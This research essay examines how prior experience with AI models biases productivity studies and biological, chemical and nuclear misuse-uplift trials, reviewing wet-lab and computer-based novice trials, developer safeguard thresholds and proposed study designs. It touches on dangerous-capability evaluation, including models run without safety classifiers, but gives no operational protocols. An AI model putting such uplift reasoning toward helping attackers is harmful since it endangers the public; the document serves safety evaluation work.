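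People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it, according to an earlier Anthropic analysis summarized in the newsletter Latent Space. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than half. Experienced users also interrupted it almost twice as often. They may have learned to watch the agent's work and step in when it goes wrong, which would be a useful skill in a long task. But the figures cover only how people supervise the agent, not how much they benefit from it, and the customer-support workers who came to follow more of their AI assistant's suggestions did not gain more from it.

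### What users believe, and what their transcripts show

Surveys can address the missing comparison by having people estimate what they would have achieved without AI. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, the median respondent estimated that their work was about twice as valuable as it would have been without AI tools. The median estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. People who used AI more gave higher estimates, as did those with more experience using it.

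A learning curve would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. The models improved greatly between March 2025 and March 2026, and respondents could hardly separate that from their own progress. They gave all three estimates in one sitting, so the apparent rise over time rests on memory and expectation. People who believe that AI doubles their output also have good reason to use it more and keep using it, so the belief may lead to experience as well as result from it. These beliefs are also doubtful, since the developers studied by Becker and colleagues thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR was able to look at the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and it concluded that both had overstated it.

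The sample adds to the uncertainty, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents had used language models for programming for 19 months on average, so the survey included few beginners. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation and corrected for it. If so, people's answers depend on what they have read about overestimation as well as on their own experience.

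Comparing the same people's answers over time would reduce the problem of differences between people, but not these errors of judgement. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) matched the answers of 95 developers at two points in time. In the second round, those whose main worry was becoming dependent on the tool reported the largest productivity gains. They may have been the tool's most skilled users, or they may have felt they were getting worse at working without it, which would also raise their perceived gain.

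METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports in a small study published in February 2026, which used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they had typed something. For example, if someone was active in 12 windows, or two hours, and the model estimated eight hours for the work, the saving would be fourfold.

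The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, because people give Claude Code tasks that suit it and some of the work would never have been worth doing by hand. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time in a sample METR examined. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did in a comparison of 34 examples.

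Even so, savings varied nearly ninefold among colleagues using the same product in the same month, which suggests that how people work with an agent could matter a great deal. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. People could plausibly learn to run several agents in parallel with practice. But METR did not compare the savings with how long each person had used Claude Code, and the person with the largest saving may simply have had more work that could run in parallel. The unaided times were also estimates for a generic engineer, so the savings figure would be wrong for anyone unusually fast or slow without AI.

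### Who can examine the records

Anthropic sells the product it studies, and it benefits commercially from the idea that customers get better at using Claude the longer they stay. It also uses its own models to judge the outcomes, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check those judgments. It did publish aggregate data and name the main alternative explanations for its March result.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the findings only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers received only aggregated categories that Claude had assigned. The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude, and the Oxford group studied how people feel while using it. METR is estimating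 how time savings differ between generations of models and has preliminarily found that newer models save considerably more time.

Some of the data needed to follow users over time already exist. For a June report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. A second round with the same people a year later, including those who had left, could show how their success and habits had changed. It would also need a question about the hours they had spent with rival chatbots, which no single company's records contain. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would at least replace remembered gains with answers given at the time.

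## Misuse trials: how experienced with models their participants were

Unlike usage records, misuse trials include a comparison group that works without a model. Their designers wanted to find out whether a model helps, not whether practice with it does, so most of the evidence about tool experience is incidental. The early trials also tested much weaker models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that RAND found no significant difference in 2024 between attack plans from teams with language models from summer 2023 and plans from teams without them. The same year, OpenAI reported an experiment with 100 people in which those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about creating a biological threat, but chance could explain the difference.

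### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It offered 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

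The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no human help. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The graders did not know who had used a model.

Before being randomly assigned to groups, all participants took a four-hour course in using language models. It covered prompting, working with images and documents, and guarding against invented answers, but its exercises did not use the trial's tasks. The course was meant to give everyone the same basic familiarity with models before the laboratory work began. Because both groups took it, the trial can't show how much it helped.

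Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

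The separate tasks were more informative:

| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Participants who dropped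 out counted as failures, so survivorship did not inflate the estimate. These results suggest a modest uplift for novices with this amount of practice.

### What the laboratory trial shows about practice

Hong and colleagues looked for moderators only in the cell-culture results, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of success for participants one standard deviation above average on each characteristic with the odds for average participants. Values above 1 mean higher odds of success.

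| Characteristic | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported prior experience with language models | 1.35 (0.84–2.17) | 0.78 (0.46–1.31) |
| Prior biology experience | 1.21 (0.75–1.95) | 0.82 (0.50–1.36) |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 (1.11–3.44) | 1.84 (0.94–3.62) |
| Amount of model use per session | – | 1.39 (0.71–2.73) |
| Images uploaded to models | – | 0.95 (0.59–1.52) |

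Participants with more experience of models did slightly better than others in the group without models, but slightly worse in the group with them. The estimated benefit from models therefore shrank with experience, and was multiplied by 0.57 for each additional standard deviation. The 95% interval for that factor, 0.28 to 1.16, includes 1, which would mean no change (P = 0.12), and chance is probably the best explanation for the surprising direction.

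Moderator tests in trials of this size usually can't rule out much, but the upper end of this interval, a factor of 1.16, is informative. Models multiplied the odds of success in cell culture by about 1.8, and a factor of 1.16 would raise that to about 2.1 for someone with one standard deviation more experience. If that person had a 55% chance of success without models, their chance with models would be 72%, compared with 69% for someone with average experience. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a large advantage for more experienced participants on this task.

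The test covers a narrow range of experience, though. The course had given even the least experienced participants some practice, and most participants were students in the Boston area in 2025, so few had probably never used a chatbot. The measure is also vague, because Hong and colleagues do not report hours or months of prior use or explain what participants were rating when they reported their experience. The only questions about models in their tables of participants' characteristics concern how useful and easy to use people found them, and someone who had barely used a model could rate it highly on both.

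Cell culture may also have been a poor test of skill at eliciting help from models, since participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it. They had more difficulty with DNA assembly. The models often produced wrong sequences or recommended wrong materials, and participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An experienced user might have caught more of these errors, or the models of mid-2025 might have been unable to do better for anyone. The trial had too few successes at DNA assembly to test which explanation was right.

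Total use during the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, but heavier use did not clearly predict success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues think this is evidence against a simple relation between the amount of use and the outcome. However, the odds ratio of 1.39 favours heavier users, and the interval includes a large benefit. People who are stuck also have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit from asking.

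About 40% of the participants with models uploaded no images for analysis to OpenAI's or Google's products, the only ones in which the researchers could count images. Some of them may have uploaded photographs to Claude, Anthropic's model, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. Not uploading images could be a sign of poor elicitation, because a photograph might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. But participants who uploaded more images were no more successful.

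Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. After about 17 hours of tasks with AI, METR's developers still believed it had saved them time. The laboratory participants had much longer to judge the models' usefulness, and dead cells are easier to notice than slow programming. Learning where a model is weak is a useful part of tool experience, but the trial does not show that it made anyone more successful.

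Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants already had or gained in the four-hour course, and they recommend more intensive and more frequent training in future trials. But participants with models kept practicing after the course, writing an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over 37 sessions. If using models for eight weeks made novices much better at getting help from them, their advantage should have grown during the trial.

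The results by task are at most weak evidence of such growth. Virus production and RNA measurement came later than pipetting and cell culture, and models raised success on them by a larger ratio. In percentage points, however, the advantage was larger in cell culture, and chance could explain the differences on both later tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models in August, and participants could switch to them. Hong and colleagues did not report how the benefit changed from week to week. Such a change would be hard to establish because tasks opened at different times and participants chose which to attempt.

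Long experience with models may also teach people less than training would. The users Zhu and colleagues followed settled most of their ways of phrasing a request within five sessions, so a person could write 850 prompts without getting much better at prompting.

### Written and programming tasks

Uplift was much larger in a trial done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, which evaluates language models and produces training data for them, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

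Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between questions where they could use models and questions where they could use only the internet. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, although some allowed four or six hours. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They typically did one task each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use models. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

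Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds-ratio interval, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without, a ratio of roughly three and a half, so the uplift is large on either scale.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI-related biological threats and defences, warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, so it would be a mistake to attribute the contrast with the laboratory trial's 1.42 to differences in practice. A model can answer a multiple-choice question, but a person has to do the physical work in a laboratory. The participants who worked at a computer may still have been unusually experienced with models. Zhang and colleagues report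 that some had worked on evaluating language models or on prompt engineering, and that the sample included expert red teamers, people who probe models for dangerous behaviour. They don't say how many such people there were or report their results separately. They also describe no training in model use before the tasks.

The ten people who took part for two months repeatedly worked with and without models, so the researchers could have compared each person's uplift in the first month and the second, which would have been rare evidence of learning. The models participants could use changed little during that time. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

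They report no such comparison, however, and it would probably have detected a learning curve only if it was steep. The published counts imply roughly 400 answers from this group, or 40 per person. If these answers were split evenly between the two months and between work with and without models, the 95% interval for a change in uplift would extend about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is as large as the trial's whole uplift. The interval would be even wider after accounting for the answers coming from only ten people.

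Zhang and colleagues measured progress within a task by asking participants for a best guess every 30 minutes. On most sets of problems, people with models kept improving, while those without models hardly did. A trial that stopped after half an hour would therefore have found less uplift. This improvement came from persisting with one problem, so a complete beginner with enough time could improve in the same way. It is not evidence that people do better on their tenth problem than on their first.

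### Models alone and novices using them

Zhang and colleagues also gave the problems directly to the models. On several sets, novices with models did worse than a model working alone:

| Set of problems | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average) |
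| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model), 11% (average) |

On the first two sets, novices would have scored far higher if they had given each question to the best model and submitted its answer unchanged. As in the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, users' answers missed much of what the model could answer. Refusals don't seem to have been the main obstacle, since about 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

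The gap doesn't point to a lack of clever prompting either. On these multiple-choice sets, the models working alone received no worked examples or follow-up questions, so pasting in the question should have nearly matched their scores. About 80% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once. Participants must have lost points in other ways, such as consulting a weaker model or overruling a correct answer. Over 80% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

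Practice could help with some of this, because someone who follows new releases may know which model is strongest in biology. But practice in other fields could also teach people to distrust models and check everything, which would have lowered their scores here. Deferring to a model doesn't always work either, since the consultants in BCG's brand task accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4.

Comparing novices with the best model also exaggerates what they could realistically gain, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, there was no gap between novices with models and the average model. Novices with models also scored higher than human experts who had only the internet, both on that test (41% against 31%) and on a virology test (28% against 22%). They evidently used enough of the models' ability to make a large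 difference, even if they left some of it unused.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions, people using models apparently did better than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that people can add something on open-ended questions. But the trial used only 18 of these questions, so a difference of seven percentage points is about one question. The researchers also stopped using the test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted online.

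The largest exception was a long virology task where models gave novices no advantage. Novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could explain. All participants had been given the scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the need to search for information. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, which takes little skill with a model.

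The laboratory trial has no comparable score for models alone, since a chatbot can't grow cells. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models scored high on biology tests but produced only a small uplift in their trial. The tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to a novice with real equipment, or the novices may have failed to get information the model could have provided. More practice would help only with the second problem, and the trial could not establish how much each contributed.

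### Trials by developers and government laboratories

Developers have often run much smaller trials while deciding how to release a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, both of which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials were about acquiring biological weapons, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They also say that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

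In groups that small, participants' experience with models could greatly affect the results even if nobody set out to study it. Suppose practised users score 30 points higher with a model than unpractised ones. A group of ten with six practised members will then average 9 points more than a group of ten with three, using the same model. A developer comparing two of its models by giving one to each group could mistake this gap for a difference between the models.

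Published reports seldom make it easy to check how experienced participants were with models. According to the *Threshold Exceedance Framework*, *STREAM (ChemBio)* found that no developer's model report met all of its reporting criteria. STREAM's examples of what to report about participants do not include how long they have used language models.

The *Threshold Exceedance Framework*, which Amazon researchers wrote with outside specialists, reports the company's own trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The trial's rules for choosing participants also omit experience with AI. For the biological part, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The chemical and radiological rules were similar, and the nuclear rules set only an upper limit.

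Some of Amazon's participants wrote an attack plan with the model, and others wrote one with only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon found material uplift, which it defines as statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological threats. One group first planned without the model and then revised the same plan with it. This controls for differences between people, but no group revised a plan without the model, so the improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of a second attempt. Participants used the model in only one stage, so the trial could not test whether they got better at using it.

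Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a three-day laboratory trial with ten of its employees who had never worked in a wet lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After second attempts, the reported totals were four with ChatGPT o1 and three without it, but the paper's account of individual attempts implies that only two people in the internet-only group succeeded. With so few participants, chance could easily explain any of these differences.

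The description of the Los Alamos participants does not include how much they had used chatbots. Prior experience may have mattered less than in other trials, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt. For beginners, this help could have made up for some of their inexperience with the tool. The internet group got the same kind of help, which made the task easier for them and probably reduced the measured uplift.

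Some of the beginners' difficulties looked easy to fix. Participants complained that reading o1's detailed answers slowed them down. An experienced user would probably have asked for shorter answers, and a newcomer could quickly learn to do the same. Other problems lay with the model. In an early version of the trial, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and process video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Better prompting would not have fixed this error, though an experienced user might have stopped trusting the instruction sooner.

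Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial by an AI developer. Ten novices used an early version of the company's Beam model to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and ten others used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that one outlier and the small sample make the averages uncertain, but concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

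The trial's design doesn't support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model. The trial could show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, but not how much either helped compared with the internet alone. Poor plans in both groups would suggest that neither model was enough for these 20 people, but would not show what more skilled users could do. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials could easily record how many hours participants had already spent using models.

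*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. It also notes that organized groups can pool their skills. A practised model user could work with someone who has laboratory training, so neither would need both kinds of experience. The participants at Los Alamos and in the trial by Hong and colleagues had to work alone.

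## How far inexperience could bias a misuse trial

The participants in a misuse trial may have less tool experience than the attackers a developer worries about. The resulting bias is the uplift at the attackers' level of tool experience minus the uplift at the participants' level, with the model, task and domain experience held constant. If the bias is positive, the trial understates the danger.

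A trial's bias can differ for each kind of attacker. If practice helps, a trial that begins with four hours of training understates the uplift for someone who has used chatbots every day for a year and slightly overstates it for someone who has never used one.

### A simple learning curve

The misuse trials have not traced how success changes with hours of practice, so any curve is a guess. A convenient one rises quickly at first and then levels off:

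p(h) = p_max − (p_max − p_0) × e^(−h/T).

Here h is the number of hours a person has spent using AI models, and p(h) is the probability that someone with that much practice succeeds at the task with a model. A complete beginner succeeds with probability p_0, and p_max is the probability that people approach after long practice. T is the number of hours a person takes to make 63% of the possible improvement, and after 3T hours they have made 95% of it.

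Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, use a curve of the same shape to describe how workers come to benefit from AI, but they assume the shape and do not fit it to data. Their curve implies that someone who has just started using AI gets no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains people made in their first hour with ChatGPT or Copilot. The formula above allows for such early gains, because p_0 can be higher than the success rate of people without a model.

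If practice with models does not change how well people do without them, the control group's success rate cancels out. The bias in percentage points is then

(p_max − p_0) × (e^(−t/T) − e^(−a/T)),

where t is the participants' hours of practice and a is the attackers'.

In an invented example, people with only the internet succeed 10% of the time, while people with a model start at 14% and approach 25% as they practice, with T = 50 hours. The table shows the model group's success rate after 4, 50 and 150 hours of practice, with the ratio to the control group's rate in brackets. It also includes three other invented curves for comparison. The last column gives the bias of a trial whose participants have four hours of practice, if the attackers have 150.

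| Invented curve | 4 hours | 50 hours | 150 hours | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example (T = 50) | 14.8% (1.5) | 21.0% (2.1) | 24.5% (2.4) | 9.6 |
| Flat | 14.8% (1.5) | 14.8% (1.5) | 14.8% (1.5) | 0 |
| Very fast learning (T = 2) | 23.5% (2.4) | 25.0% (2.5) | 25.0% (2.5) | 1.5 |
| Very slow learning (T = 500) | 14.1% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.5) | 16.9% (1.7) | 2.8 |

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success rate. In the main example, a trial with users who have four hours of experience finds a ratio of 1.5, so the model stays below the threshold. A trial with users who have 50 hours would have put it above. The ratio reaches 2 at about 39 hours, roughly a working week.

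With the flat curve, the four-hour trial gives the same result, but here it is right for every attacker. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by testing people at only one level of experience, however many take part. They also need to test people at a second level.

The bias is small if people learn very fast, because participants learn most of what they can in four hours of training. It is also small if people learn very slowly, because an attacker improves little even in 150 hours. With these training times, the bias is largest when T is about 40 hours, so the main example is close to the worst case for a given gap between p_0 and p_max.

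Participants also gain experience during a trial, which can reduce the bias in a long trial but not in a one-day trial. If people in an eight-week trial took a four-hour course and then spent a quarter of their 148 laboratory hours using models, they would finish with 41 hours of practice. In the main example, their success rate would then be 20.2%, and the remaining bias would be about 4 points instead of nearly 10.

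### Applying an observed gap to the wet-lab trial

The only large-scale estimate of how success differs with tool experience comes from Anthropic's records. Longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 10% more often, in relative terms, than newer users'. Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied novices' success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42. If practised users succeeded 10% more often than the participants did, and the control group did no better, the ratio would be 1.42 × 1.1, or about 1.56, well inside the trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks, and a 10% improvement would have raised that number by 0.4.

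Even a correction this small can matter near a threshold. If the uncertainty around 1.42 is roughly lognormal, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 14%, and the correction would raise it to about 22%. (The same distribution gives an 86% chance that models helped at all, close to the published 85.5%.) For the central estimate to reach 2, practised users would have to succeed 41% more often than the participants, which is about four times the gap in Anthropic's records. Any trial report could include this break-even figure, the threshold divided by the observed ratio. It requires no new data and would let readers judge whether practice could plausibly make that much difference.

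The 1.56 ratio is only an illustration. Anthropic's gap between longer-term and newer users may come from who signs up and who stays, and it measures their success when using a model, not how much the model helps them. If practised people would also do 10% better than others without a model, the ratio would stay at 1.42. The wet-lab participants had taken a course and sent hundreds of prompts, so they may have resembled the longer-term users more than the newer ones.

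A relative gain on one task also can't simply be assumed to hold for an easier or harder one. A rise from 50% to 55% is a relative gain of 10%, and it multiplies the odds of success by 1.22. The same change in odds would raise success in the core laboratory sequence from 5.2% to 6.3%, a relative gain of 21%, but in cell culture from 68.8% to 72.9%, a relative gain of only 6%. Anthropic's data don't show whether relative gains or odds are the right scale to use.

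### Reasons to expect a larger bias

The average conversation with Claude is a single task, but an attack takes many steps, and a small advantage at each step compounds. Someone who was 10% more likely to succeed at each of five independent steps would be 61% more likely to complete all five. The 61% figure is probably too high, since real steps are not independent and skill with a chatbot won't help with all of them. If it helped with two of the five, the overall advantage would be 21%.

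Dangerous tasks are also harder than most office work, which may leave more room for practice to help, but only if the model can do the task. If a model can't work out a correct DNA sequence, better prompting won't produce one. In the formula, difficulty lowers p_0 but may lower p_max just as much.

Attackers may be more determined than paid volunteers. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have other motives and constraints. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to models only during the four-hour sessions and forbade them to study the tasks at home. An attacker could carry on all evening and return to a failed step for months. But determination is different from experience with the tools, and a trial could partly make up for a lack of it with longer days and larger bonuses. Greater determination adds to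 the bias from inexperience mainly because determined people will practise more.

They could also practise for much longer than anyone in a trial. The slowdown in METR's first developer trial did not visibly shrink over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor, but this is weak evidence about what would happen over the next 500 hours. None of the randomized trials has measured how much people benefit from habits they build up over months.

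### Reasons to expect a smaller bias

Many would-be attackers may be new to AI, in which case a trial with newcomers is the right one. Suppose that 90% of attackers have four hours of practice and 10% have 150. In the main example, their average success rate would be 15.8%, barely above the 14.8% that the trial finds. But an average is a poor guide to this kind of risk, because one success may be enough for a catastrophe. The 10% with more practice would account for about 15% of all successes, and more if practised people were also the most likely to try. Complete newcomers are also presumably becoming rarer. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a study repeated with the same group six months later would no longer be comparable, partly because people would by then be more familiar with language models.

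The best-supported reason to expect a smaller bias is that novices can't easily check what a model tells them. Workplace users learn partly by finding out when the model was wrong, but someone new to virology may be unable to tell which sentence in a protocol is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognize an incomplete answer or think of the right follow-up question, and that this may explain why AI systems help trained scientists more than they helped the participants.

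Cho and colleagues build the same idea into their model. For tasks that AI does reliably, people with less ability gain the most. For tasks it does less reliably, the benefit rises with a person's own ability, because capable people notice the errors. They also suggest that ability affects how fast people learn to use the tools. In their example, people with programming experience quickly learn to use a coding agent effectively, while results vary more among people without that experience. If they are right, a learning curve measured among workers in their own field would overstate the gains for a biology novice, who would learn more slowly and level off lower.

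This argument is limited because some ways of checking an answer require no knowledge of the subject. A practised user can put the same question to a second model, or ask what the cells should look like tomorrow if all is going well. These habits might help a novice a good deal in a laboratory, where the condition of the cells eventually shows whether the advice worked. They may have been less useful in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices who deferred to the models tended to do better.

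Physical skill limits what any user can achieve, but its effect on the bias depends on how uplift is measured. Suppose success requires both correct instructions and a physical skill that only one person in ten has. If 40% of people without a model get correct instructions, compared with 50% of newcomers with one and 80% of practised users, their overall success rates are 4%, 5% and 8%. A trial of newcomers would then understate practised users' uplift by only 3 percentage points. Measured as a ratio, however, uplift is 1.25 for newcomers and 2 for practised users, the same as if everyone had the skill. For a developer whose threshold is a ratio, a physical bottleneck therefore leaves the bias just as large and mainly makes it harder to detect, because so few people succeed.

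Practice may also matter less as models improve. When a model prompts the user for missing details, or flags a problem in a photograph without being told to look, the user has less to do. Cho and colleagues discuss the view that better AI will eventually make human factors unimportant. They reply that human factors will still matter, but that results will depend less on people's ability to spot errors and more on how flexible an organization's goals are and how well its incentives work. That may hold for companies, but it gives little reason to expect practice to keep mattering for an attacker working alone, who has no managers or targets to get in the way. Cho and colleagues themselves say that a more reliable AI narrows the range of tasks on which the user has to catch its errors.

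On the other hand, newer products give users more to learn. A user can now run several agents at once, and METR's own staff differed nearly ninefold in how much time they saved with the same coding agent. So better models could raise both p_0 and p_max, and it isn't obvious which would rise faster.

We can't estimate the size of the bias from these considerations, but they make it unwise to treat the 10% gap as either a minimum or a maximum. The arguments for a smaller bias have somewhat more evidence, because people in several trials failed to pick out the right answer. The argument that small advantages compound over many steps rests on arithmetic, and no trial has tested it.

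### Why teaching the subject is not a correction

If researchers taught inexperienced participants some biology first to compensate, the developer would be measuring uplift for a different group of attackers, because people who have taken a laboratory course are no longer novices in the subject.

The teaching would also help the control group. In another invented example, a short course raises success without a model from 10% to 30%, and success with a model from 14.8% to 33%. The ratio between the two groups falls from about 1.5 to 1.1. It could instead rise if the course taught people enough to recognize the model's mistakes. The developer could not learn from either result what a practised chatbot user who knows no biology could do. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models gave no advantage on a virology task for which everyone had received the relevant scientific paper.

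A trial of people with some training is still worth running, because attackers may have training too. Developers should report its results separately, because it answers a different question from a trial of novices.

The same problem can arise by accident in a course on using AI. If the exercises involve growing cells, participants learn some cell culture as well as prompting. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the exercises generic and training both groups. If only the group with models had taken the course, any biology they learned from it would have looked like uplift from the model.

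### Designs that would measure or reduce the bias

The easiest improvement is to record tool experience properly. A questionnaire could ask how many hours people have used AI models in the past six months, which products they used and for what kind of work. This takes a few minutes, and with participants' consent researchers could check the answers against account histories. The check is worthwhile because one developer in METR's first trial misreported more than 100 hours of earlier use. Recorded hours show where a trial's participants are on the learning curve, but not the shape of the curve.

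Researchers can then report results by experience at no extra cost, but the estimates will be imprecise. In a trial of 150 people split evenly by experience and by access, with a pass-or-fail task that about half of them pass, the difference in uplift between the experience groups would have a 95% interval of about 32 percentage points either side. Pooling ten such trials that used the same question about hours would narrow this to about 10 points, or somewhat more because tasks and models would differ. A standard question is therefore most useful when many trials use it. Each trial's report should include the success rates and intervals for each group, since a statement that experience made no significant difference can't be pooled. Even pooled results would show only an association between experience and uplift.

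Another option is to train participants until they pass a practical test. For example, they might have to get a model to find the error in a recipe, or show that a source it cited does not exist. The trial would then measure uplift among people with a known minimum of skill, which a course of fixed length can't guarantee. Researchers would have to design the test and show that it predicts success at other tasks, and Anand and Idan's trouble measuring skill with AI suggests that this won't be easy. Some participants will need far more training than others. If those who never pass have to leave, the remaining group will be more able than the novices the trial was meant to represent. Training can also make people perform worse, as it may have done in BCG's brand task.

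Researchers can isolate the effect of practice only by randomly assigning how much of it people get. In the main example, the rates are 14.8% after 4 hours of practice and 24.5% after 150 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 265 people in each of two groups. Each person in one group would have to practice for an extra 146 hours, or about 39,000 hours across the group, compared with the roughly 23,000 hours that all the participants in the wet-lab trial spent in the laboratory. Stopping at 50 hours of practice would save time per person, but detecting the smaller difference would require about 615 people in each group.

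*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 265 to about 450. Researchers could reduce these numbers by measuring how far people get instead of whether they finish, as Hong and colleagues did with their intermediate steps. Adding a third group with only internet access would let the same trial estimate uplift at both levels of practice.

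In a trial that randomized practice, participants would practise on unrelated work, whereas an attacker would practise on the attack. The result would therefore reflect general skill with models but not what people learn about using them for biology.

Recruiting people who are already practised with AI models avoids the need to train them. A trial could add a group of, say, 60 people who have used AI models for at least 500 hours and have never studied biology. As with the other participants, it would randomly give half of them a model and half only the internet. This would directly estimate uplift for the attackers that a newcomer trial misses. It would not show whether practice caused any extra gain, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know only what such people can do. With 60 people, the estimate would still be very rough, with an interval of about 25 percentage points either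 side for a task with a success rate near one half. For a developer that can make only one addition to its usual trial, this group is probably the best choice.

A related design pairs each novice with a practised model user who also knows nothing about the subject. Pairs would show how well a novice could do with skilled use of the model, without months of training. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that uplift in groups also matters if the feared attacker is a group or an institution. But two people may do better than one regardless of their skill with the model, so the control group would need pairs as well, and the trial would need twice as many people.

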